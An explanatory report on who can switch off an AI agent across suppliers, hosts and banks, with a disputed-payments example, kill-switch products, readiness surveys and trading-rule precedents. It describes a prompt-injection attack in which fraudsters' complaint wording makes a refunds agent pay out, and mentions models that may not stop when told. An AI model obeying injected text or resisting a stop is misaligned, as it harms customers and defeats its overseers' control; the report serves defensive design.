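# Who holds the shutdown capability in layered AI supply chains

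## The companies behind an AI agent and what each can switch off

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting in other computer systems. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can look up a record, act on what it finds, check the result and keep going until it has finished or needs a person. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and look for fraud, but few of them own everything their agent runs on. Often a software firm builds the agent on another firm's model, which runs on a cloud company's computers, and each of these companies can switch off something different.

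A company in this position must be able to stop the agent and to keep operating without the suppliers behind it. A bank with no other way to handle customer complaints will hesitate to turn the agent off, even if the switch works well.

### Layers, roles and contracts

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, pre-trained models, and the applications that people use. A chip maker has little to switch off once its chips are in a data centre, and a supplier of training data has finished its work before the model goes on sale. The power to interrupt a running agent lies with the companies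 that provide the computing infrastructure, the model, and the application.

The *deployer* is the firm that uses an agent in its own business. An *agent supplier* is a software company that sells an agent built on someone else's model. A *model vendor* develops a model and sells access to it. A *model host* is a cloud company that runs models for customers, often ones made by other companies.

One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. The FSB describes global technology companies that sell both models and the infrastructure for running them. Such a company holds both the vendor's switch and the host's switch. A closed model may tie its users to the vendor's infrastructure, but a firm can download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters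 the developer has published, and run it on its own machines, where the developer cannot turn it off.

Contracts are usually between neighbouring companies in the chain. A bank signs with the agent supplier, and the agent supplier signs with the model vendor or the host. Regulators use the term "nth-party" providers for companies further back, which belong to a supplier's supply chain but support the service the bank receives. A bank may therefore depend continuously on a model vendor with which it has no contract.

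### One disputed payment

Suppose a bank investigates disputed payments with an agent it bought from an agent supplier. The supplier pays for access to a vendor's model, which runs in a model host's data centres under the supplier's account. A customer tells the bank that she never made a £180 card payment to an online shop.

A bank employee logs the complaint, and the bank's case system puts it in the agent's queue. Up to this point the bank controls everything. It chose which disputes the agent may handle, and it issued the agent a credential, a digital key that lets it read the bank's transaction records and post refunds of up to £250. Larger refunds need human approval. The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers of this kind, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

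The agent software, which runs on the supplier's servers, then receives the case. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: the model, the tools, the environment in which the agent runs, and a "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. The supplier wrote the harness, and the bank can adjust a few settings in it. The software combines its standing instructions, the customer's complaint and a list of available tools into a request. It sends the request to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

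The request arrives at the host's computers, which run the vendor's model and return a reply. The vendor decides which versions of the model to offer and on what terms, while the host controls the machines and the account. The reply is only text, so it might specify a lookup of the customer's last 90 days of payments, but the model cannot open the bank's records itself. The agent software reads the reply, uses the bank's credential to fetch the payments, and sends them back to the model in a new request. This loop may run dozens of times for a single complaint. The FSB warned in a June 2026 consultation report that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong in any of them.

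Finally, the agent posts a £180 refund to the customer's account and files a claim in the card network's dispute system to recover the money from the shop's bank. The company that operates the dispute system decides who may connect to it, and neither the customer's bank nor any of its AI suppliers owns that system.

The split in this example is ordinary. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the same arrangement in general terms. The cloud provider hosts the environment, the model provider controls the model, tool providers run their own interfaces, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. The paper's example, also from finance, is a pair of agents that summarise employee data for compliance checks and depend on models they do not host.

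### Stop, withdrawal, switch-over and exit

People use "shutting down the AI" for at least four different events.

A *stop* ends an agent's ability to act, including its access to other systems. A *withdrawal* happens when a model vendor, a model host or a government ends access to a model, whether or not the deployer agrees. A *switch-over* keeps a function running by moving it to another model, another system or human staff. An *exit* means leaving a provider altogether, and an exit plan is a documented and tested plan for doing that without unacceptable disruption.

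Withdrawing the model does not fully stop an agent. Suppose the vendor withdraws the model at 2 p.m., with 60 disputes open. The agent software's next request returns an error, and the model produces no new decisions. But the credential still works, and anyone who has obtained it can still use it. Refunds that the agent approved before 2 p.m. are in a payment queue and will go out that evening. The claims it filed with the card network are still live. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, a financial technology trade article, makes the general point that cutting off computing power may prevent the next model response while actions already under way continue.

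Withdrawing the model may not pause the agent. Many systems have *failover*, automatic rerouting to a backup when the first service stops responding. If the agent supplier has set up a second vendor's model as the backup, the software will send its next request there, and the disputes agent will carry on with a model that the bank may never have tested. The bank might not notice for some time. The FSB identifies a risk that suppliers may change the models beneath their products without adequate notice. Failover is useful during an outage, but it is a problem when somebody withdrew the model because it was dangerous and the backup has the same fault.

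Suppose instead that at two o'clock the bank itself revokes the agent's credential and freezes its queue. A full stop involves more steps, but after these two nothing further happens to anyone's money. The bank has no switch-over, though, so the 60 disputes stay open and new ones keep arriving. The staff who used to investigate them may have moved to other jobs.

Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers will not disable a failing system because important work would halt with it. They recommend choosing and testing a fallback in advance, whether manual processing, fallback rules, a reduced service or an alternative system. Duffus and May both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, so they have a commercial interest in banks believing they are unprepared, but their reasoning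 holds up regardless.

JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, also separates stopping an agent from handling its unfinished work. It recommends that firms consider keeping the ability to halt, suspend or constrain an agent or revoke its access. Where appropriate, an agent should also be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand over to a person or another process, or end its activity without losing data. The bank says it is building these practices and that many of them are not yet uniform across the industry, so the response shows what a careful deployer thinks it needs but doesn't yet establish that these practices work.

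Switch-over and exit differ mostly in how final they are. The bank could pass its disputes to human staff for an afternoon and go back to the agent the next day. Exit would mean ending the contract, getting its case records back and permanently replacing the agent. The bank could also exit from the wrong company, replacing its agent supplier only to find that the new one uses the same model. This is quite likely, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents relied on three model families.

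None of these four events reverses what the agent has already done. For example, stopping the agent does not recover a refund it has already sent to a fraudster.

### Who holds which switch

The table below applies to the disputed-payments agent. The speeds in it are estimates based on how each switch works, counted from the moment somebody decides to use it. Reaching that decision may take far longer.

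| Party | What it can switch off | How precisely | How fast | What it can see of the agent's conduct | Whom else the switch affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the bank) | The agent's credentials for the bank's systems, its queue of cases, and any controls the supplier provides | One agent, one permission or one type of refund | Minutes, if staff have the authority and have practised | Refunds, complaints and case outcomes; little of the model's workings | The bank's own customers and staff |
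| Agent supplier | The agent software | One customer's service or the whole product | Minutes | Each step the software takes, for all its customers; not always the final result | Every firm using the product, if it halts the product |
| Model vendor | Access to the model | One account, one model version or all access | Seconds to minutes for new requests | At most, separate requests and replies | Every customer of that account or model |
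| Model host | The account, the running model or the computers | From one account up to a whole data centre | Seconds to minutes for an account; longer for a site | Traffic and account records; access to content depends on the contract and the set-up | From one customer to many unrelated ones |
| Operator of connected systems (the card network) | Access to its own system | The agent alone, if it has its own credential; otherwise the bank's whole connection | Minutes, subject to its rules | Only the requests that reach it | Possibly all of the bank's card disputes |
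| Government | Whatever the law allows it to order a company to switch off | A model, a company or a site | Hours to days, since a company must carry out the order | Little, beyond what companies report | Potentially every user of a model |

Several of these entries depend on choices made long before any emergency. For example, the vendor's customer in this chain is the agent supplier, so if the supplier runs all its banks through one account, the vendor cannot cut off one bank's misbehaving agent without cutting off the others. The card network has a similar problem if the agent shares a login with the bank's human staff. JPMorganChase suggests giving agents individual identifiers so that firms can tell an agent's actions from a person's. A bank that also gives each agent its own credential can cut off one agent without cutting off other agents or staff.

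The host's least precise option is to close a data centre, but trading systems, settlement and compliance archives may share the building with the target, as A-Team Insight points out, and the target may restart in another region. Isolating one customer's workload is more proportionate, but the operator has to know in advance where that workload runs and what depends on it.

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed giving governments the power to shut down AI systems. British MPs have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create last-resort powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that use them. The government had not endorsed the amendment when A-Team Insight described it. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to the consultancy Gartner, it would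 require major developers to maintain shutdown capabilities and would let the federal government throttle or shut down models in an emergency. Governments can also use existing powers, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two Claude models.

### Seeing the harm and holding the switch

Fraudsters might find wording that, when typed into the complaint box, makes the disputes agent approve refunds it should refuse. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent has to process. The bank's fraud team would notice first, because refunds would rise and the same few accounts would keep receiving them. The model vendor would have to find the pattern among requests from thousands of customers, and each refund decision might look reasonable on its own.

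A company that supplies only the model may see less of an agent's work than one that also runs the agent product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents request, from customers using Anthropic's public API. The researchers could not reliably group separate requests into sessions, and they could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place or whether a customer's staff reviewed every action. With Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, they could follow the work from start to finish. This is one vendor's account from early 2026, and others may have better tools. Where a separate host runs the model, the vendor's view also depends on what the host passes on.

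Users can also lack information that others in the chain have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they want from a system but may not know about limitations that somebody further back has already identified. It concludes that no single actor sees or controls the whole chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the same gap from an engineering perspective. Each party's components affect the others' systems, but not every party can see or control the result. If the vendor discovers that a new version of its model handles foreign currencies badly, the bank will learn of it either from a notice or by losing money.

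This mismatch weakens the bank's ability to stop the refunds less than one might expect, because the bank controls the agent's access to the money. It issued the credential and can revoke it, whatever the vendor knows or does. The vendor's switch would be a poor way to stop the refunds, since it would interrupt other customers' agents over a problem at one bank, on evidence that the vendor mostly lacks. That switch suits faults in the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar division for risk management: a vendor cannot fully anticipate the risks of using particular tools in a particular setting, but some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every agent.

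The bank is much worse off if it buys a finished service. Duffus and May give the example of debt collection, where an outside company's AI contacts the bank's customers directly, using that company's credentials and systems. The bank can stop sending it new cases, but it may be unable to stop calls already under way, and it may not learn that complaints are rising unless the contract requires the company to pass them on. Duffus and May say the vendor often has the power to spot a problem and take the system offline, while the bank answers to the regulator. That description fits this arrangement better than it fits the disputes agent.

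Even with a good switch of its own, the bank needs help from companies further up the chain to repair the model, keep it available or find out why it failed. JPMorganChase acknowledges that when firms use agents from outside suppliers, their controls may depend on the capabilities and information those suppliers provide. It asked the FSB to support minimum controls and disclosure for such suppliers. Banks have an interest in others carrying this burden, but a deployer also can't build a revocation control into software it doesn't own.

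## How a firm stops an agent it has deployed

Revoking the disputes agent's credential is the most useful single step the bank can take, but a complete stop takes about eight. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and somebody has to deal with whatever the agent left half done afterwards.

### From the first alert to the restart

An automatic alert can easily catch a sudden jump in refunds to a few accounts, but slow errors are harder to catch, and a shutdown switch doesn't help until someone notices them. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji describes a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, which he calls a failure of monitoring.

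Next, someone has to decide whether to stop the agent. Duffus and May want each bank to name one person who can take a system offline and to set the conditions for doing so in advance. They argue that when authority is spread across a committee, the decision tends to stall when speed matters. A bank could also make stopping the default. OpenAI's responders must pause a suspect agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

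The third step is to halt the running sessions. A session is one run of the agent, here its work on one complaint. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, offers two ways to do this in its Agent Kill Switch. Its *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* explains that a soft stop lets work in progress finish, while a hard stop cuts the agent's traffic at once. If the agent is paying fraudsters, a soft stop lets the payments in progress go through. But a hard stop can leave a customer's refund posted without the matching claim against the shop's bank, and the customer's bank then bears the cost until an employee files the claim by hand.

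Staff then cut off the agent's credentials. An agent often uses its credential to obtain tokens, which are temporary passes that other systems accept. Disabling the agent's identity prevents it from getting new tokens, but staff also have to revoke any that are still valid.

An agent may also have started other agents and given them part of its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that stopping an agent may require intervention on each of its sub-agents, and proposes that revoking a credential should invalidate every credential derived from it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the control system marks all the sub-agents' permissions invalid, alerts the software running them and reports any it cannot reach. If the revocation takes longer than a preset limit, a person takes over. Both papers propose designs, so the product a bank has bought may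 not work this way.

The firm must deal separately with instructions the agent has already sent. A bank can cancel a refund that is still in a queue, much as a trading firm's kill function cancels orders that have not yet gone through. A completed action needs a second action to offset it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus these compensating actions, where they exist. For example, the bank can debit the account of an honest customer who received a refund by mistake, but it cannot recover the money this way if a fraudster has already withdrawn it.

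For that reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human approval before an agent commits to anything irreversible or of high value. It also suggests contracts with cancellation periods, but warns that people can use them only at human speed. The disputes bank already requires approval above £250, but a fraudster can avoid that check by asking for £240.

Staff should save the evidence before they shut down the agent's software, because the shutdown may erase the record of what the agent was doing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes a log that records when the revocation happened, how long it took to spread, which actions finished before it took effect, and what exposure remains.

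The rules cover restarting least. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, surveys 40 AI governance instruments. It finds binding requirements on stopping in only seven of them, and none gives a complete account of what to preserve or when operation may resume. The bank therefore has to write its own conditions for restarting. It might require the supplier to show that the agent now rejects the fraudsters' wording, and then have a person approve every refund for the first week.

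### Nine minutes in the disputes queue

An invented timeline of the fraudsters' prompt-injection attack shows what can get through while a firm is stopping an agent. The agent is working on eight complaints at once. It passes card-network claims to a second agent, which files them over the bank's connection using its own token. The bank issued both agents' tokens, which last an hour. Refunds wait in a queue for the evening payment run. The timeline starts at minute 0 with the order to stop.

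| Minute | What the bank's staff do | What the agents still do |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | An alert shows refunds to six accounts at five times the usual rate | Work normally |
| −8 | An analyst finds the same odd wording in nine complaints and calls the operations manager | Work normally |
| 0 | The manager orders the stop | Continue with eight open complaints |
| 1 | Staff freeze the queue of new cases | Continue with the same eight |
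| 3 | Staff cancel the sessions in the supplier's console, which reports success | Two refunds already on their way reach the payment queue at minute 4 |
| 5 | Staff disable the first agent's identity | The second agent, whose token still works, files three claims by minute 8 |
| 9 | Staff revoke both agents' tokens | Nothing: the bank's systems refuse every request |
| 14 | The payments team holds that evening's refunds | Nothing |

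Five actions, two refunds and three claims, finish after the order to stop. The payments team catches the refunds before the evening run, so they do no damage. The claims have already reached another company, so the bank has to ask the card network to withdraw them. If staff had revoked both tokens at minute 1, the bank's systems would have rejected all five actions.

Suppose the larger loss came the previous evening, when 19 fraudulent refunds worth about £4,100 went out in the payment run. A faster shutdown switch would not have saved that money, though an earlier alert might have. The bank also took 20 minutes after the alert to order the shutdown and only nine more to carry it out, so a clearer rule about who decides would have helped more than a better console.

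### How much to stop

MuleSoft's switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Blocking one request prevents one refund, but the agent may try again at its next step. Halting a session stops work on one complaint and leaves the rest of the service running. MuleSoft also advertises a pause that preserves the session's state, which suits an unusual case that an employee wants to review. Halting or pausing one session does little against fraudsters who are submitting dozens of complaints.

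The bank could instead remove only the agent's permission to post refunds. The agent could still gather the evidence and draft a decision for an employee to approve. This takes some staff time and keeps most of the service running, but the agent would still be reading customers' payment records and filing claims while influenced by someone else's instructions. If the bank doesn't yet understand the fault, it should stop the whole agent and let all disputes wait or go to staff.

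Halting the company account stops every agent on it, including those unrelated to disputes. A bank might need to do this when it cannot tell which agents are affected. It might also have no choice, since Staufer and colleagues found that some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all agents or withdraw the deployment.

How much of an agent the bank should stop at first depends on how much harm a delay would do. Customers with a disputed payment can usually wait another hour, so the bank can stop the whole agent that handles disputes, investigate, and then restore whatever is safe. But halting an agent that blocks stolen cards as people use them could, within an hour, let through more fraud than the agent's fault was causing. In that case the bank would do better to stop only part of the agent at first, or to have fixed rules ready to take over.

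### Why the switch sits outside the agent's software

In the timeline, the supplier's console showed the sessions as cancelled while two refunds were still in progress. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, looked for similar faults in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action already under way could take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five another action from the same step could go through during the pause, so an employee might click "reject" on something that has already happened.

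Khan's main tests used small programs without an AI model, so the fault is in ordinary software and a better-behaved model would not fix it. The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in working businesses.

A model may also fail to stop when told to, which is another reason to put the control where the agent cannot override it.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one way to build this. A separate connector holds the credentials, and the agent has no access to them. The agent can request a refund, but the connector must obtain a current permission before it carries out any consequential action. The bank can stop the agent by no longer granting permissions, without having to find every session or rely on any of them to end properly.

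Khan built a gate on a similar principle. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each action. But he was testing his own design, and the result depends on every action passing through the gate. If an engineer has left the agent a second route into the payment system, such as an old login from the pilot project, the gate won't block actions taken through that route.

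An outside switch usually reaches the agent over a network, so it can stop working when the network fails. TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends that an agent enter a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its switch. The bank would then lose its disputes service whenever the connection failed, which is inconvenient but much safer than leaving an agent running that nobody can reach.

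### What commercial kill switches switch off

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents, but the products do quite different things. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects when a trigger keeps starting an agent on the same record, so that the customer doesn't pay for useless runs. It would not stop the disputes agent, because that agent is handling a new complaint each time.

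Okta, which sells software for managing logins, uses the term for a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Tokens already issued stay valid, which is the gap between minutes 5 and 9 in the timeline. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, but for now it tells customers who want a quick response to set up their own alerts and written procedures.

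MuleSoft's detector watches the traffic between agents and models for signs of problems such as prompt injection or leaks of personal data, and flags the agent responsible. An employee reviews the flags and decides whether to quarantine the agent. According to MuleSoft's setup guide, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, no agent is quarantined without that review. A log records who acted and when, and the screen used to quarantine an agent can also be used to restore its access later.

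In its announcement, MuleSoft promises enforcement at the level of credentials and identity, but the setup guide describes only a block on the agent's access to models. The block works only at gateways that the customer manages itself, and only where the customer has switched the policy on. The agent's credential for the payment system would still work, as it would if a vendor withdrew the model. "Restore" returns the agent to service but does not reverse any payments.

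The bank in the disputes example could not use this switch. Its agent runs on the supplier's servers and calls the model from there, so the traffic never passes through a gateway belonging to the bank. The supplier could install the product, but the bank would then have to ask the supplier to use the switch.

### Where the bank needs its supplier

The bank can carry out most of the timeline without outside help because it runs the case and payment queues and issued the tokens. It needs the supplier's software to cancel the sessions at minute 3, but that turned out to be the least effective step. It needs the supplier more afterwards, because the supplier has the record of what the agent read and how the model replied, and only the supplier can change the agent's standing instructions.

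The firm has less precise control if the supplier holds the credentials. Suppose the bank gave the supplier one long-lived key to its systems, and the supplier issues tokens to each of its agents. The bank can still cancel the key, but this also cuts off every other product that uses it, perhaps including the one that sends customers fraud alerts. Only the supplier can cut off the disputes agent alone. A bank can avoid this by requiring a separate key for each agent when it signs the contract, since separate keys are awkward to arrange during an incident.

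If the agent works entirely on the supplier's systems, as in the debt-collection example, the contract determines whether the supplier has to halt open cases when the bank asks. Duffus and May point out that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority over the system unless the contract grants it, which older software agreements typically don't. They would also require the supplier to report incidents promptly and say when it changes the model.

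A right to demand a stop is of little use if nobody at the supplier responds in time, so the contract should give a response time in minutes and the bank should test it. TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure the response time and check that the credentials have stopped working. Including the supplier in a drill would also show whether the bank has the right phone number.

### How many firms are ready

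A Wolters Kluwer survey does not support the headline of the article that covered it, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), published in the trade newspaper American Banker on 10 June. The 72% figure is the one most likely to come up in this debate.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. Most were fairly senior, and their employers ranged from community banks with under $1 billion in assets under management to institutions with over $50 billion. When asked "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?", 37.83% chose regulatory reporting for AI failures and 34.35% chose model kill-switch protocols. The rest chose one of the other two options, customer remediation and preparedness for adversarial attacks.

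The 72% is the sum of the first two answers. More than half of the people in it chose regulatory reporting, which doesn't show whether their banks can switch off a model. The other respondents in the 72%, about 79 people, said kill-switch protocols were their bank's weakest area, but every bank has a weakest area, even one that is good at all four. If everyone had answered at random, any two of the four options would have drawn about 50% combined. The survey also counted people rather than banks.

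The result was misdescribed before the story reached the newspaper. A Wolters Kluwer (2026) press release on 28 May described the 34.35% as people saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", but respondents were not asked that. An alarming number is useful to a company that sells compliance products, though the company's own Duffus and May described the result correctly in August. The survey does show that many bankers consider stopping a model one of their weaker points.

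In February 2026 ISACA, a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit and security, asked 681 of these professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 21% said within half an hour, and 59% did not know. Some of those who did not know may have colleagues who do. But one would expect people in these roles to know, and in an emergency, not knowing the procedure may be little better than not having one. ISACA offers training and credentials in this field, so it has an interest in the results, and the poll covered organisations in general rather than banks specifically.

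Academic studies are more independent, but they cover products and incidents rather than banks' readiness. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agent products they examined had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products had no documented way to do so despite running autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers read public documentation up to the end of 2025 and did not test the controls, so some of the four may have had undocumented stop controls, and some of the documented controls may work badly.

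Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. This figure probably overstates the problem, because an agent that somebody stops in the first minute may never be recorded, and the database includes deepfakes and self-driving cars as well as business software.

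His breakdown of the cases where a stop was possible but absent is more useful to a bank. In cases of economic harm such as fraud, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In cases involving agentic systems, the technical means were mostly missing. The disputes agent is an agentic system that causes economic harm, so the bank should check for both unclear authority and missing technical means.

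## The off switch in algorithmic trading rules

Financial law already requires an off switch for algorithmic trading software. This software decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing, and often sends the order to an exchange without a person checking it. Rules in the United States and the European Union specify who must be able to block or cancel those orders. The American rule was already in force in August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital had one of the best-known failures.

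### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight sent orders to the market through a program called SMARS, which received a customer's "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to fill it. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

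In late July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused the yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

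Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

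Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight lacked several ordinary controls. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight did know how to build an automatic shutdown, since it had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

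The SEC also found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Nothing in the order suggests that Knight needed a supplier's permission to disconnect. The bank in the disputed-payments example took 20 minutes to decide on a stop, a delay that would have cost about $200 million at Knight's average rate of loss.

In the first enforcement action under the market access rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was far larger than the penalty, and the risk of such a loss gives brokers a much stronger reason to build these controls.

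### The American rule on exclusive control

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar platform, including those that let customers use their connection. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Because these controls act before an order reaches the market, they are more like a filter than a switch. The rule does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC treated Knight's lack of guidance on disconnecting as a breach of the general duty to manage risk.

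The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and be the only one able to adjust them in real time. Even a sister company cannot hold the controls for the broker. The broker can use another company's software as long as the broker controls it and that company is independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. The broker must also investigate whether the software works, rather than rely on the software company's assurances.

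The main exception lets a broker hand over only specific regulatory controls, such as checking whether somebody may trade a particular security, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. This requires a thorough review and a written contract. The first broker cannot hand over the financial limits this way, and it remains responsible for the controls it does hand over. Brokers that route orders between markets on an exchange's behalf are also exempt, though they must still block erroneous orders. The rule does not cover brokers that only clear trades, which means they handle settlement and guarantee their clients' obligations.

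A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the broker's controls comply, but in practice the broker can still lose some of its exclusive control. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists common failings. Some firms relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, and some let a trading platform set financial limits that the firms should have set themselves.

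### What the EU requires a kill switch to do

The EU rule is more explicit. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it trades on. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, which it needs in order to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

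*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with one decision. The firm does not need a single button or piece of software to do this. *Emergency Controls*, from the trading software company CQG, describes a page the company built to meet the requirement. After confirming the request, a user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm.

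The regulation also requires that compliance staff either have access to the switch or be able to contact someone who does at all times. A trading system must disable itself after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A sensible limit on repetitions might have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

If Knight had cancelled every open order after ten minutes, it would still have owned many shares it didn't want. The European Commission therefore requires firms to plan another way to manage outstanding orders and positions, to be able to shut down without disrupting the market, and to test these arrangements every year.

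### Several switches on the same order

A small trading firm often reaches an exchange through a larger firm's connection, an arrangement known as direct electronic access. If the small firm's algorithm starts buying the same share over and over, several companies can intervene under EU rules.

| Party | What it can do | Whether it needs anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders | No, but it can ask the exchange if its own systems fail |
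| Access provider | Block or cancel the firm's orders, stop the flow or withdraw access | No |
| Clearing firm | Set trading and position limits, and ask the exchange to suspend a member | Yes, the exchange has to carry out the suspension |
| Exchange | Suspend a member, and cancel unexecuted orders in certain cases | No |

Every order must pass through the access provider's controls. These controls must be separate from the trading firm's own, and only the provider may change their settings. The provider is responsible for trades that clients make under its trading code, so it has a strong reason to use its off switch.

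Separate EU rules for trading venues, published in the EUR-Lex legal database, set out the exchange's powers. The exchange can suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a clearing member, the authorities or, in some cases, the clearing house. It can cancel a member's orders if the member has a technical problem and can't cancel them itself, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. This gives the market some protection when the firm at fault is slow or confused, as Knight was. But each exchange sees only the orders it receives, and Knight was sending orders to several.

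### What supervisors say about AI in trading

Some firms already use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which older software then turns into orders, often with no human in between. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how existing rules apply to these systems. The briefing is not binding, and neither the kill-switch regulation nor the wider EU law behind it specifically addresses AI.

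An AI agent that chooses an order's price or size falls under the algorithmic trading rules even if a trader approves every order, because software still sets part of the order. The rules don't cover an agent that only points out an opportunity, as long as the trade itself isn't automated.

ESMA also says that a firm that outsources its algorithms should keep "the unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate algorithmic trading" without the supplier's consent or help. The disputes bank would like to have this capacity over its agent. Elsewhere in the briefing, though, ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a supplier's system, and lets it rely on the supplier's contractual promise to meet technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself. A firm can satisfy both passages if it can stop the orders somewhere outside the supplier's system. The law firm CMS writes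 in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that it is unclear how responsibility would work in practice when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it.

The briefing suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning components or replacing an outside provider. A firm that rents its model can only do this if the vendor tells it that the model has changed.

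Supervisors have found gaps even with conventional algorithms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked a sample of trading firms against the UK version of these rules in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The weaknesses included unclear ownership of trade controls, according to *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. ESMA ran a similar exercise in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, and found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that these were not always robust.

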